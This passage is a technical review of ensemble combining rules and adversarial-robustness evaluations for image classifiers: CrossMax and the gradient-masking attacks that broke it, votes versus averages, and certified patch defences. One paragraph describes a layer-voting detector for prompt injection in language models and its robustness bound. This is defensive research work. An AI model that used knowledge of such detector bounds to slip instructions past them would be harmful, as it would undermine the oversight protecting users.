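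| 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| 4 | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −2, −4 |
| 5 (attacked) | 0, 1, 20 | −20, −19, 0 | −20, −18, 0 |
| Combined | mean: 4, 2.4, 4.6 | | median: 0, −2, −4 |

The logit mean picks car and CrossMax picks dog.

A majority vote would also have picked dog. If dog is the favourite of more than half of the members, more than half of dog's values are 0 after step 1. Step 2 leaves them at 0, so dog's median is 0, the highest possible score. Another class can match it only if more than half of the members also give that class their best value, which would require exact ties that real logits almost never produce. CrossMax with the median therefore returns the same label as a majority vote whenever one label has more than half the votes, and it can be more robust than a vote only on images where no label has a majority.

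The rule tolerates fewer captured layers when it uses the k-th highest value. Any class ranked first by k members scores 0, so when k is 3, an attacker who captures three layers can make a wrong class tie with the correct one, however many layers there are.

The second subtraction also removes most of the difference between classes when members are very similar. If all five members had logits of 5, 3 and 0, every class would score 0 and CrossMax could not choose a class. CrossMax compares how much the members disagree about each class. It works on ordinary images because members share the same top class, which scores exactly 0 for all of them after step 1, and differ a little on every other class.

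### The original evidence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan first tested the rule on ten ResNet18 networks adapted to CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They attacked each way of combining the networks' outputs with the two strongest parts of AutoAttack. At 8/255, accuracy fell to about 0% with both the mean and the plain median of the logits. If the attack had corrupted only a minority of the networks, the median should have done much better than the mean.

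CrossMax did better than ordinary combining, with 17 times the accuracy according to the paper. The text gives this ratio for a budget of 8/255, but the plot's caption gives it for 6/255. At 8/255, the ordinary ensembles' accuracy is so close to zero that a ratio isn't very informative.

They also tested the two subtractions separately and in both orders, at 4/255.

| Subtractions before the median | Accuracy under attack (%) |
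|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Member's maximum only | 4 |
| Class's maximum only | 0 |
| Member's maximum, then class's maximum (CrossMax) | 22 |
| Class's maximum, then member's maximum | 0 |

The two zeros probably have little to do with attacks. If a rule first subtracts each class's maximum across members, adding 10 to every member's dog logit changes nothing, because the maximum also rises by 10. Such a rule discards the evidence that the members share, so it should also do badly on clean images. The remaining result is 22% against 4%, for a rule that nearly always agrees with a simple vote, which the experiment did not include.

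The full defence has two more parts. It turns each image into four noisy, slightly shifted copies at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 and feeds them together to one network. It also trains a small classifier on each layer of that network and combines the layers' predictions with CrossMax, which gives a "self-ensemble". The defence uses layers because, in an experiment, attacks on the last layer's label left the earlier layers mostly predicting the original class, and attacks on early layers did not fool later ones. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker targets all the layers together.

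Using ResNet152, a much deeper network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported the following results at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for random defences.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions, no combining | 41.44 | 25.00 |
| Self-ensemble over layers | 53.12 | 46.29 |
| CrossMax over the last three saved versions of one network | 67.97 | 47.66 |
| CrossMax over three self-ensembles | 71.88 | 48.16 |

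The best entries on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, scored 73.71% and 42.67%, both with adversarial training. CrossMax came close to the first score and beat the second without adversarial training. Its CIFAR-10 result is based on 128 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 80%.

The apparent 27-point gain on CIFAR-10 in the third row should have raised suspicion. It came from combining three versions of a network saved a few minutes or hours apart in one training run. Such versions are nearly identical and should share nearly all their weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the strength of this effect somewhat surprising.

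### Why attacks on a plain average fool CrossMax

The simplest check is to attack an easier version of the same ensemble. In the code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan trained ten models and combined them with CrossMax and, separately, as a standard ensemble. He ran PGD against each combination to make a batch of adversarial examples, then scored both combinations on both batches.

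| Examples made against | CrossMax accuracy (%) | Standard ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Standard ensemble | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The first row alone is enough to discredit the direct attack. The examples made against CrossMax barely fooled even the standard ensemble, which the second row confirms is easy to fool, so the attack had found hardly any good adversarial examples. A few seconds of PGD against the standard ensemble did find them, and they worked just as well on CrossMax. This is a very clear case of gradient masking. Jordan suggests that the original paper's figure, about 17% by his reading, was lower than his 77.8% because the paper used a stronger attack that partly overcame the masking.

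The formula's gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. Suppose all ten members classify an image as a dog. Dog's score is then exactly 0 and stays there when the image changes slightly, so the attacker gets no gradient for lowering it. Car's score is the median of the members' values for car after step 1, minus the highest of those values. The gradient for raising it increases the value in a middle-ranked member and decreases it in the member where it is highest. The other members contribute nothing to the gradient. Following it brings the members' values for car closer together, but those values can match exactly while every member confidently rejects car. When the members are already nearly identical, as with three saved versions of one network, there is even less gradient to follow.

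A mean has none of these problems, because every member contributes to the gradient at every step, and every contribution pushes towards car and away from dog. Once the perturbation has turned more than half of the members to car, CrossMax must also return car. The mean and CrossMax may disagree about an image where a minority of members is wildly wrong, but the attacker doesn't need such an image if the members share enough weaknesses.

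Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) used the same idea against the full defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They replaced CrossMax with a mean in the released code, optimised adversarial examples against that version and tested them on the original defence. In the 2025 revision of their paper, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Both tests used 100 images, so the final figures are uncertain by about six or seven points either way, which is much smaller than either drop.

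They also ran a unit test of the attack, which sets up cases where an adversarial example is known to exist and counts how often the attack finds it. The attack found it in only 60% of cases, so when the attack fails on an image, there may well still be adversarial examples nearby.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training, they kept both subtractions but replaced the second-highest value with a mean. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they reasoned that it would have collapsed if the robustness had come from accidental masking. But they attacked each version only with adversarial examples made against that version, and the version with the mean still contained the second subtraction. They did not try one version's adversarial examples on the other, a test that later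 exposed the problem.

The same comparison happens to show how noisy its results are, because two of its rules are the same classifier. One takes a plain mean of the members' logits, and the other subtracts each member's maximum logit before taking the mean. Subtracting the same number from all of a member's logits never changes which class has the highest mean, yet accuracy was 40.62% with the first rule and 48.44% with the second. Since two runs of one defence differed by about eight points, the other gaps in the comparison need to be a good deal larger than that before they count for much.

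Another argument for the defence was that attacks on it looked meaningful. When an attack pushed a picture of a pear towards "apple", the picture gained an edge that divided it into two apples, whereas an attack on an ordinary classifier would have produced noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look interpretable to people will also be robust. This defence is now a strong counterexample, because its gradients contained recognisable features of the target class and still led attackers away from the small perturbations that worked.

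### The bug, and what robustness remained

The first version of the re-evaluation, in November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack restarted. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. The code correctly limited the change within each round to 8/255, but it measured that limit from the round's starting image instead of the original photograph. When Fort reran the code, the largest change from the original was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is enough to obscure the picture.

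Jie Zhang confirmed the error in an email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The 10.9% and 13.6% figures come from the corrected attack. A single line of code comparing each final image with its original would have revealed the mistake, and any attack that runs in rounds should include this check.

The correction affects the exact numbers but not the main finding. Fort objects that the attack used a quick demonstration version of the defence. With all 54 layers of ResNet152 and a properly limited adaptive attack, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is better than 13.6%, though the two tests used different models and the 13.6% figure is uncertain. It is still less than half of the 48% in the original paper and about half the accuracy of the best adversarially trained model on the leaderboard.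 Some real robustness probably remains, but neither evaluation shows how much of it comes from CrossMax and how much from the noisy low-resolution inputs, which reportedly gave 25% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without any combining.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly agreed with the model that a house was a road and that a sea was a mountain. This could well happen with CIFAR images, which are tiny and sometimes ambiguous even before an attack. But two chosen images and a short list of answers can't establish how often it happens. For such cases to bring accuracy back up to 48%, they would have to make up more than half of the successful attacks. Testing that would require a random sample of attacked images,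 the full list of classes and the unaltered originals for comparison.

Voting across layers has since been applied to language models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads. Several layers each classify the material as safe or unsafe, and the system raises an alarm only if at least Γ of them classify it as unsafe. Each layer has a radius, the size of the smallest change to the model's internal representation that would flip that layer's classification. A change smaller than the Γ-th smallest radius can't flip Γ layers, so it can't cause a false alarm. The paper calls this radius the exact limit, but the argument supports only a lower bound, because flipping Γ layers with a single change may require a larger one. The bound also applies to changes in the internal representation, and altering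 a few words of the text may change that representation a lot.

### Which stand-in should a tester attack?

Attacking the members' mean was the right substitute for attacking CrossMax, but it was too weak against the vote that Devvrit and colleagues studied, where it left 65% of images correctly classified and the weakest-member attack left 57%. The results differ because the ensembles had different kinds of members. Jordan trained ten similar networks, so a perturbation that fooled their mean also fooled most of them. In the vote, one of the three models was much weaker than the others, so an attack could succeed against the mean by fooling that model alone.

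Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, built an attack that adjusts to both situations. At each step, it gives every member a weight equal to how much the combined margin would change if that member's margin changed a little:

weight(m) = ∂(combined margin) / ∂(margin of member m)

The members with the largest weights then dominate the gradient. A vote has no usable derivative, so the attack first replaces each member's label with a softmax of its logits divided by 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on the top class. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero. When the rule sums logits, pushing such a member further can still help the attack, so the attack mixes the weighted members with the ordinary combined output.

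Yu and colleagues used it on four published methods for training diverse ensembles, and combined each ensemble's outputs in three ways. In one case, they repeated the original evaluation of a three-member ensemble trained by a method called ADP, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The ensemble kept 41.6% accuracy with a vote and 3.4% with a logit mean. Under their strongest attack, it kept 0.3% with the vote and 0.2% with the mean, so nearly all of the vote's advantage had come from the weakness of the original test.

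The next table gives accuracy under the strongest attack for ensembles of eight members, at the same budget.

| Training method | Probability mean | Majority vote | Logit mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DVERGE | 55.6 | 46.1 | 60.5 |
| GAL | 27.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 |
| TRS | 15.6 | 10.7 | 18.2 |

The logit mean scores highest every time, although it is the only one of these rules whose result a single member can overturn. It beats the vote by 7 to 14 points for three of the four ensembles. These figures are upper bounds on the vote's true robustness, so better attacks on the vote could only widen the gap. A likely reason is that a small perturbation moves many members a little rather than a few members a lot, and a vote gives little protection against that.

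This conflicts with the 2020 result, in which the vote beat the sum by more than five points. The weak PGD model partly explains the difference, since a vote protects against weak members. When Devvrit and colleagues used models that were about equally robust, the vote beat the sum by little more than a point, 59.17% to 57.9%, and both figures came from the best of several ensembles. The comparison may also have favoured the vote, since AutoAttack could follow the sum's gradient directly but had to attack the vote through a stand-in.

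A tester therefore shouldn't rely on any single stand-in for the real rule. It is safer to attack the mean of the logits, the mean of the probabilities, a softened vote and the weakest correct member, then run every resulting image through the real rule. An original image counts as robust only if none of its altered versions fools that rule. Running all four attacks takes more computation than running one, but each needs only the members' ordinary gradients.

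Comparing rules by their provable guarantees also avoids the problem, because masked gradients can't inflate a proof. *CEAR* (2026) compares two robust rules this way, a geometric median and a weighted combination that gives more influence to reliable members. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that classifiers label with high confidence, the geometric median gave the best guarantees against small perturbations. On TinyImageNet, where the members were less confident, the weighted combination was better at almost every perturbation size.

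## What is lost when outputs are not averaged?

A vote, a median and a trimmed mean all ignore part of what the members produce. This protects the result from outliers, but when there are none, it makes the result less precise, and sometimes wrong where an average would have been right.

### The price of a median in extra draws

Suppose the margin for one image varies from draw to draw in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The usual measure of imprecision is the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Over N draws,

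variance of the mean = σ²/N

variance of the median ≈ (π/2) × σ²/N

For large N, the variance of the median of N draws is about 1/(4Nf²), where f is the height of the distribution's curve at its median. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is about πσ²/(2N). This is π/2, or about 1.57, times the mean's variance of σ²/N, so the median needs roughly 57% more draws to be as precise as the mean. With only five draws, the median's variance is about 43% higher than the mean's.

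A vote also needs more draws than averaging to reach the same accuracy. With two classes and an odd number of draws, the winner depends only on whether the median margin is positive. If an image's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, a single draw is wrong 42% of the time. The mean of 101 margins is wrong 2.2% of the time, and a vote over the same draws is wrong 5.3% of the time. The vote needs about 157 draws to match the mean's error rate.

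The mean is more precise than the median when the margins follow a bell curve, but the median can be more precise if margins often fall far from the centre. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the mean needs twice as many draws as the median to be equally precise. A defender can check which case applies by plotting the margins of a few hundred draws.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* makes a related argument for its prompt-injection detector, which can add up the layers' scores instead of counting how many layers raise an alarm. If each of L layers contains the same weak signal and independent noise, the total signal is proportional to L, while the total noise is proportional to only √L. With 16 layers, a signal that is half the size of the noise in each layer is twice the size of the noise in the sum. The noise is unlikely to be fully independent, though, because the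 layers process the same text one after another.

### When a narrow majority is wrong

Without averaging, nearly undecided draws can outweigh a few confident ones, which is a bigger loss than the loss of precision. Suppose five draws of the dog photograph have margins of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 5 and 5, so three slightly favour car and two strongly favour dog. Car wins the vote three to two, and it also wins under the median margin, which is −0.1. Dog wins under the logit mean, because the mean margin is 1.94. Dog also wins under the probability mean, because the five probabilities for dog (0.475 three times and 0.993 twice) average 0.68.

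An attacker can produce such a majority with little change to the margins. Suppose the logit margins for five reconstructions were originally 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. Lowering the three weakest by 1.1 each overturns the vote with a total change of 3.3, while overturning the logit mean takes a total change of more than 13. If the perturbation lowers all five margins equally, the vote fails once the drop exceeds 1, the probability mean fails at about 2.3, and the logit mean fails at 2.6.

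With other margins, the vote holds out longer than the logit mean. If five draws have margins of 3, 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, lowering every margin equally overturns the logit mean at a drop of 2 but the vote only at a drop of 3. In general, the logit mean withstands a larger equal drop than the vote when the average margin is above the median margin. Otherwise, the vote does at least as well. The logit mean usually beat the vote in Yu and colleagues' ensembles, which may have had many members with small margins and a few with large ones.

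Trimming and clipping lie between the extremes. The table shows how many extra draws each rule needs and its result on the margins of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 5 and 5. The numbers of extra draws assume a close decision between two classes, many draws, and normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 2.5, about the same as in the example.

| Rule | Extra draws needed to match the logit mean | Result in the example |
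|---|---|---|
| Logit mean | 0% | dog, by 1.94 |
| Trimmed mean, a fifth dropped at each end | 14% | dog, by 1.6 |
| Clipped mean, margins limited to ±2.5 | 11% | dog, by 0.94 |
| Probability mean | 11% | dog, 0.68 to 0.32 |
| Median | 57% | car, by 0.1 |
| Majority vote | 57% | car, 3 votes to 2 |

The middle three rules seem to offer the best trade-off. Each needs little more than 10% extra draws, and a single extreme draw that would overturn the logit mean doesn't change its result. Trimming and clipping are adjustable. Dropping a tenth of the values at each end requires 6% more draws, and dropping a quarter requires 20% more. Lowering the limit of the clipped mean makes it behave more like a vote, and in the example it picks car once the limit falls below 0.15.

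With more than two classes, a vote, a probability mean and a logit mean can each pick a different class. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) illustrates this with three sets of logits. As another example, suppose two draws have logits of 1.9, 0 and 2 for dog, wolf and fox, and a third has 0, 3 and −3. Fox wins the vote by two to one. Wolf has the highest average probability, 0.36, because the third draw gives it a probability of 0.95. Dog has the highest average logit, 1.27, although it ranks second in every draw.

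We cannot tell from those numbers which animal is in the picture, or from the five margins above whether the photograph shows a car. If it does, and the attack has succeeded on two draws, the vote is right and both averages are wrong. Averaging is better only if confident draws are more likely to be correct than less confident ones, and an attacker will try to prevent that. Confidence was already misleading in Devvrit and colleagues' ensemble, where the least robust model was often the most certain.

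### Ties, coarse probabilities and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. When it assigns a label with 70% probability, that label should be correct about 70% of the time. Calibration matters when a system does more than pick a label, for instance by sending doubtful images to a person.

The share of votes a label receives measures how stable the label is under the defence's own noise. It is not the probability that the label is correct, because the classifier can give the same wrong label for every reconstruction. If five reconstructions each give dog a probability of 0.6, dog gets 100% of the votes, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%.

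Vote shares are also coarse. Five draws allow only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so a rule that refers every image below 90% to a person will refer every image without a unanimous vote. An even number of draws can also tie. If ten draws are each equally likely to go either way, they split five to five about a quarter of the time. How ties are treated can change published results. Kassis and colleagues counted a vote of ten as lost only if at least six draws were wrong, so a five-five split counted in the defence's favour. Averages of real-valued scores almost never tie, so the mean probability is a convenient tie-breaker for a vote.

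The averages don't give the same probability either. In the narrow-majority example, averaging the probabilities gives dog 68%, while averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives 87%. Adding the five margins would be correct if the draws were independent evidence, each probability were calibrated, and dog and car were equally likely beforehand. The total of 9.7 corresponds to 99.99%. But purified draws come from one photograph and go through one classifier, so they largely repeat the same evidence, and adding their margins would count it five times.

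An experiment with random image transformations suggests how much information a vote discards. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) trains a second classifier on the full distribution of probabilities that the network assigns to the transformed copies. One test used CIFAR-100 images on which a simple one-step attack had failed, so the undefended network classified all of them correctly. After random resizing and padding, a majority vote was right on 65.7% of them, and the second classifier, a random forest, was right on 79.5%. The forest had also learned how the transformations affect the network's probabilities, so a plain average might not recover the whole of this roughly 14-point difference.

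A defender can test whether confidence is worth using by comparing the accuracy of high-confidence and low-confidence draws on attacked images. Confidence that tracks accuracy on clean images may not do so under attack. If attacked draws with a margin of 5 are wrong as often as those with a margin of 0.1, discarding confidence loses no useful information.

### Defences that chose to average

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, gave an early and clear argument for combining many draws. Their defence is the energy-based purifier mentioned earlier, which makes 1,500 small random adjustments to each copy of an image. They defined the defended classifier as the average logits over all possible purifications:

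F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

where T is one random purification and f the classifier. Although T is random, F is not, so a given image either fools F or doesn't.

They estimated F from 150 draws. With about ten, many images got different labels from one run to the next, even though 150 draws classified them correctly every time. A tester who used ten draws would have counted some of these random errors as successful attacks. Their attack averaged 15 draws at each step to save time. Whenever the 15-draw average gave a wrong label, they checked the image with 150 draws before counting the attack as successful.

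This is a good argument for using many draws, but it doesn't favour averaging over voting, because a vote over enough draws also settles on one label. Hill and colleagues note that averaging probabilities would work too. The choice does affect the amount of computation. At 1,500 adjustments per draw, averaging 150 draws takes 225,000 adjustments for one image. If the margins follow a bell curve, a vote would need about 236 draws, or 354,000 adjustments, to reach the same precision.

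At the time, the defence had 84.12% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and appeared about nine points more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the attack used BPDA, which approximates gradients, and Du and colleagues later broke a retrained version of the defence with exact gradients. Averaging made the combination rule easy to differentiate, but the purifier before it was still hard to differentiate.

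*E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent defence that averages the logits of three "student" networks trained on the probabilities of a "teacher" network. This training method, called distillation, usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, because a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. In E-SMAD, the correct class always has the lowest temperature, and each student gets a different random assignment of higher temperatures to the other classes, so that the students learn different relations between classes.

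Naseem and colleagues give two reasons for averaging logits instead of probabilities or votes. Averaging logits keeps the relative sizes of the students' scores, which follows directly from the formula. It also lets the ensemble use the differences in what the students have learned, which they say makes the decision less sensitive to small perturbations. Their experiments don't isolate this effect, because they compare the ensemble with the teacher and with the average student but not with a vote or a probability mean over the same three students.

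The ensemble also adds little on CIFAR-10. With temperatures from 20 to 29, it raised clean accuracy from the average student's 90.65% to 91.83%, but PGD succeeded slightly more often against the ensemble (88.7% of images) than against the average student (87.8%). The biggest gain was on MNIST at the lowest temperatures, where the ensemble reduced PGD's success rate from 27.07% to 16.00%.

The CIFAR-10 tests also show a likely sign of gradient masking. The basic iterative method usually differs from PGD only in starting from the unaltered image, yet with the same budget, step size and number of steps, it succeeded on 40.5% of images, 48 points below PGD's rate. Such similar attacks should not differ that much. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 20 or more during training probably also makes the students produce very large logits. Without that division at test time, softmax would turn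 them into probabilities close to 0 or 1, and averaging those probabilities would be almost the same as taking a vote. The choice of combination rule could therefore matter more in E-SMAD than in most ensembles, which could be tested by applying the other rules to the same three outputs.

*HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images that combines five models, also averages logits. The stated reason is that softmax compresses large differences and can hide disagreement between the models. A logit margin of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 and a margin of 10 becomes 0.99995, so the two contribute almost equally to an average of probabilities. That compression helps a defender who expects attacks, because it also limits how much one model with an extreme output can affect the average.

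### Smooth gradients for training and testing

Averages are easier to attack with gradients than votes or medians, as the tests of CrossMax showed, which makes it easier to measure a defense's robustness accurately. The gradients of an average are also less noisy. A median passes on the gradient of only one draw for each class, so an attacker who computes 20 draws gets a gradient about as noisy as that of a single draw.

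Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, show how much this noise matters. Their defence applies 14 random transformations to each copy of an image and averages the probabilities. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the defence's accuracy, in percent, under attacks with different objectives, using ten draws per step.

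| What the attack tries to increase | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the draws' separate losses (ordinary EOT) | 82.34 | 73.36 | 71.70 |
| Loss of the probability mean | 82.37 | 71.05 | 65.06 |
| Wrong class's lead in the logit mean | 80.67 | 66.11 | 58.26 |

The attack on the logit mean was the strongest, even though the defence averages probabilities. Its gradients also varied least from draw to draw. An attack that averages the same quantity as the defence is therefore not always the strongest, because softmax can make its gradients vanish. In 200-step attacks, increasing the draws per step from five to 20 reduced accuracy from 70.67% to 62.48% for the attack on the logit mean but didn't strengthen ordinary EOT.

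The order of the transformations was another source of noise. When Sitawarin and colleagues used the same random order for all draws within a step, accuracy under ordinary EOT dropped from 70.79% to 51.44%. Their full attack, which also uses momentum and gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, reduced accuracy to 6.34%.

Adversarial training also benefits from smooth gradients, because it needs strong attacks on the current model at every step and must pass the resulting error back to every member. An ensemble that votes would need a smooth approximation of the vote to be trained this way. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged the predictions of two networks, attacked the average, and updated both networks to reduce its error. For comparison, they adversarially trained two networks separately and averaged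 them only at test time, and also trained one wider network with about as many parameters as the pair. They attribute the robustness to training the ensemble as a single model, and found that this made better use of a given amount of computation than one larger network did.

Averaging doesn't make adversarial training easy, however, if the draws are very noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random-transformation defence against a 50-step version of their attack. Accuracy under the full attack rose from 29.91% to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, still below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, and only from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette. They attribute the limited gains to the short attack, since the full one needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off.

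### Has anyone compared the rules fairly?

A fair comparison would apply every combining rule to the same random reconstructions and test each rule with the strongest attack against it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for averages, votes and medians over purified images.

In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues tested their random-transformation defence with three ways of combining predictions, which were voting, averaging probabilities and averaging logits, over a range of numbers of draws. Voting gave poor accuracy on clean inputs and averaging logits gave poor robustness, so they chose averaging probabilities as the best compromise. But their main attack targets the averaged logits, and they describe no separate attack for each rule, so averaging logits may have done badly partly because the attack suited it. Yu and colleagues did adapt their attack to each rule, and averaging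 logits performed best. However, they combined networks with separate parameters, which may differ from one another much more than draws from one purifier do.

Two studies from 2026 touch on this question. Koziak and Guo compared a plain average with an agreement-weighted average over the same kinds of altered views, and the weighted average consistently did better. But both rules are averages, and the attacks targeted a separate model rather than either rule. Lin and colleagues choose the rule for each purifier in advance, using the rule's accuracy on clean inputs. This prevents a defender from picking whichever rule looks best under attack, but the rule with the best clean accuracy may not be the most robust.

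The missing experiment would not take much more computation than existing ones. Most of the computation goes into the attacks, and the tester can reuse the attacked images for every rule. Once the tester has the logits of, say, 50 purified copies, applying six rules to them takes almost no computation. Using the same images also makes the comparison far more precise. If two rules disagree on 5% of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.7 points, compared with more than 4 points for two separate runs on 256 images each with accuracies near 40%.

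## Can the input be split so that an attack reaches only a few members?

Voting protects against an attack that corrupts a minority of members, but each reconstruction is made from the whole photograph, so a change to the photograph can affect them all. Some defences instead give each member a different part of the input. An attacker who can alter only a small area, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign, then reaches only a few members, and counting the votes can prove that the decision won't change.

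### How large a lead is safe?

Suppose the winning class has A votes, its closest rival has B, and the attacker can reach at most k members. At worst, all k of them had voted for the winner and now switch to the rival. The winner keeps at least A − k votes and the rival gets at most B + k, so the winner stays ahead if

A − k > B + k, which is the same as A − B > 2k

The bound holds whatever the attacker makes those k members output. It also holds for the sum of the members' probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but not for a sum of logits.

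The hard part is finding k, the number of members an attack can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, find it from geometry. Each member receives one vertical band of the image, with the rest left blank. A band starts at every column and wraps around at the edge, so a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, has 32 overlapping bands. The attacker may replace a square patch anywhere in the image with any content.

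Take bands 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide that covers columns i to i + 4. A band touches the patch only if it starts between column i − 3 and column i + 4, which gives eight possible starting points. For a patch of width m and bands of width s, the general formula is

bands reached = m + s − 1

Here k is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so the lead must exceed 16 votes, or equal 16 if the tie-break favours the leader. A split of 25 to 7 is safe against every patch of that size, while a split of 23 to 9 might not be. Because the defence uses all 32 bands, the guarantee is exact, unlike guarantees based on random noise.

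Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly and can prove safe. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 5 × 5 patch.

| Band width | Bands a patch can reach | Lead must exceed | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.58 | 50.94 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.04 | 58.08 |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.68 | 52.90 |
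| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.26 | 45.12 |

Wider bands make each member more accurate, but the patch reaches more members. At width 11, the vote has to be almost unanimous, and it still is for 45% of images.

The shape of the parts matters as much as their size. When each member receives a band of 128 pixels, 25% of members receive part of the patch. An earlier design gave each member pixels scattered at random over the image. With 25 scattered pixels per member, about 46% of members received part of the patch, and certified accuracy was only 13.28%. With 50, about 72% did, and the defence could not certify any predictions.

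A faint change to the whole image defeats band voting because it reaches all 32 bands. With k = 32, the lead would have to exceed 64 votes, but there are only 32. Levine and Feizi say they have no guarantee in this case. When they attacked the defence with small changes to every pixel, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

Two separate patches are already too many, because they can reach 16 bands of width 4 and the lead would have to exceed 32. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a similar criticism about medical images, where artefacts may be irregular or appear in several places.

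### Masking the suspicious evidence

An ordinary image network also combines many local scores, but each score depends on too much of the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, each score draws on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole input. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found that a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet picture raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%. The final label was wrong 99.9% of the time, partly because the patch produced extremely large logits that dominated the average.

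PatchGuard therefore uses a network whose local scores each depend on a small region, for example 17 × 17 pixels. If those regions are 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect a window of at most 6 × 6 scores out of 26 × 26, or about 5%. An attacker who controls so few scores has to make them very large to win, and PatchGuard removes the largest concentration of evidence:

1. It sets all negative scores to zero.
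2. For each class, it finds the window with the most evidence for that class.
3. It deletes that window and adds up the remaining scores. The class with the highest total wins.

For a wrong class, let t be the evidence outside the attacked window and e the evidence the attacker creates inside it. The defence deletes the strongest window, whose evidence e′ is at least e. The class is left with t + e − e′, which can't exceed t however large the attacker makes the scores.

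The attacker can erase the correct class's evidence inside the patch, and the defence then deletes that class's strongest remaining window. The image is certified if the correct class still scores above every rival's t for every possible patch position.

Masking exploits the adjacency of the corrupted members, which the 2k bound does not account for. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, adding masking to band voting raised certified accuracy from 14.0% to 15.7%. Masking with the small-region network reached 26.0%. An earlier defence that clipped the logits of the same kind of network, without masking them, reached 7.1%, though differences in training explain part of that gap.

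### Hiding a part instead of showing only a part

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence from some of the same researchers, reverses this design by showing each member the whole picture except for one masked square. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers any possible patch. Most members may still see the patch, so the defence can't rely on a majority vote and has to find a member whose mask covers it.

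If all the first-round labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it runs a second round, taking each member that disagrees with the majority and adding every possible second mask to that member's picture. If a disagreeing member's label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns that label. If no member's does, it returns the majority label.

This works on any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. For such an image, the member whose mask covers the patch predicts the correct label, and adding a second mask doesn't change that prediction. If a dissenting member predicts a wrong label, its prediction changes to the correct one when a second mask covers the patch.

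*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, far above PatchGuard's results. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so it can use a much stronger one than PatchGuard does.

Classifying an image correctly under every pair of masks is very hard when a small detail decides the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used 36 masks, and so 666 predictions per image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs. It certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training on images with pairs of masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0% for the better of two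 networks.

That network was also right on 85.7% of signs with actual patches, but the attack had targeted the undefended version. The defended network's accuracy against an attacker who knows about the masks should be between 60.0% and 85.7%.

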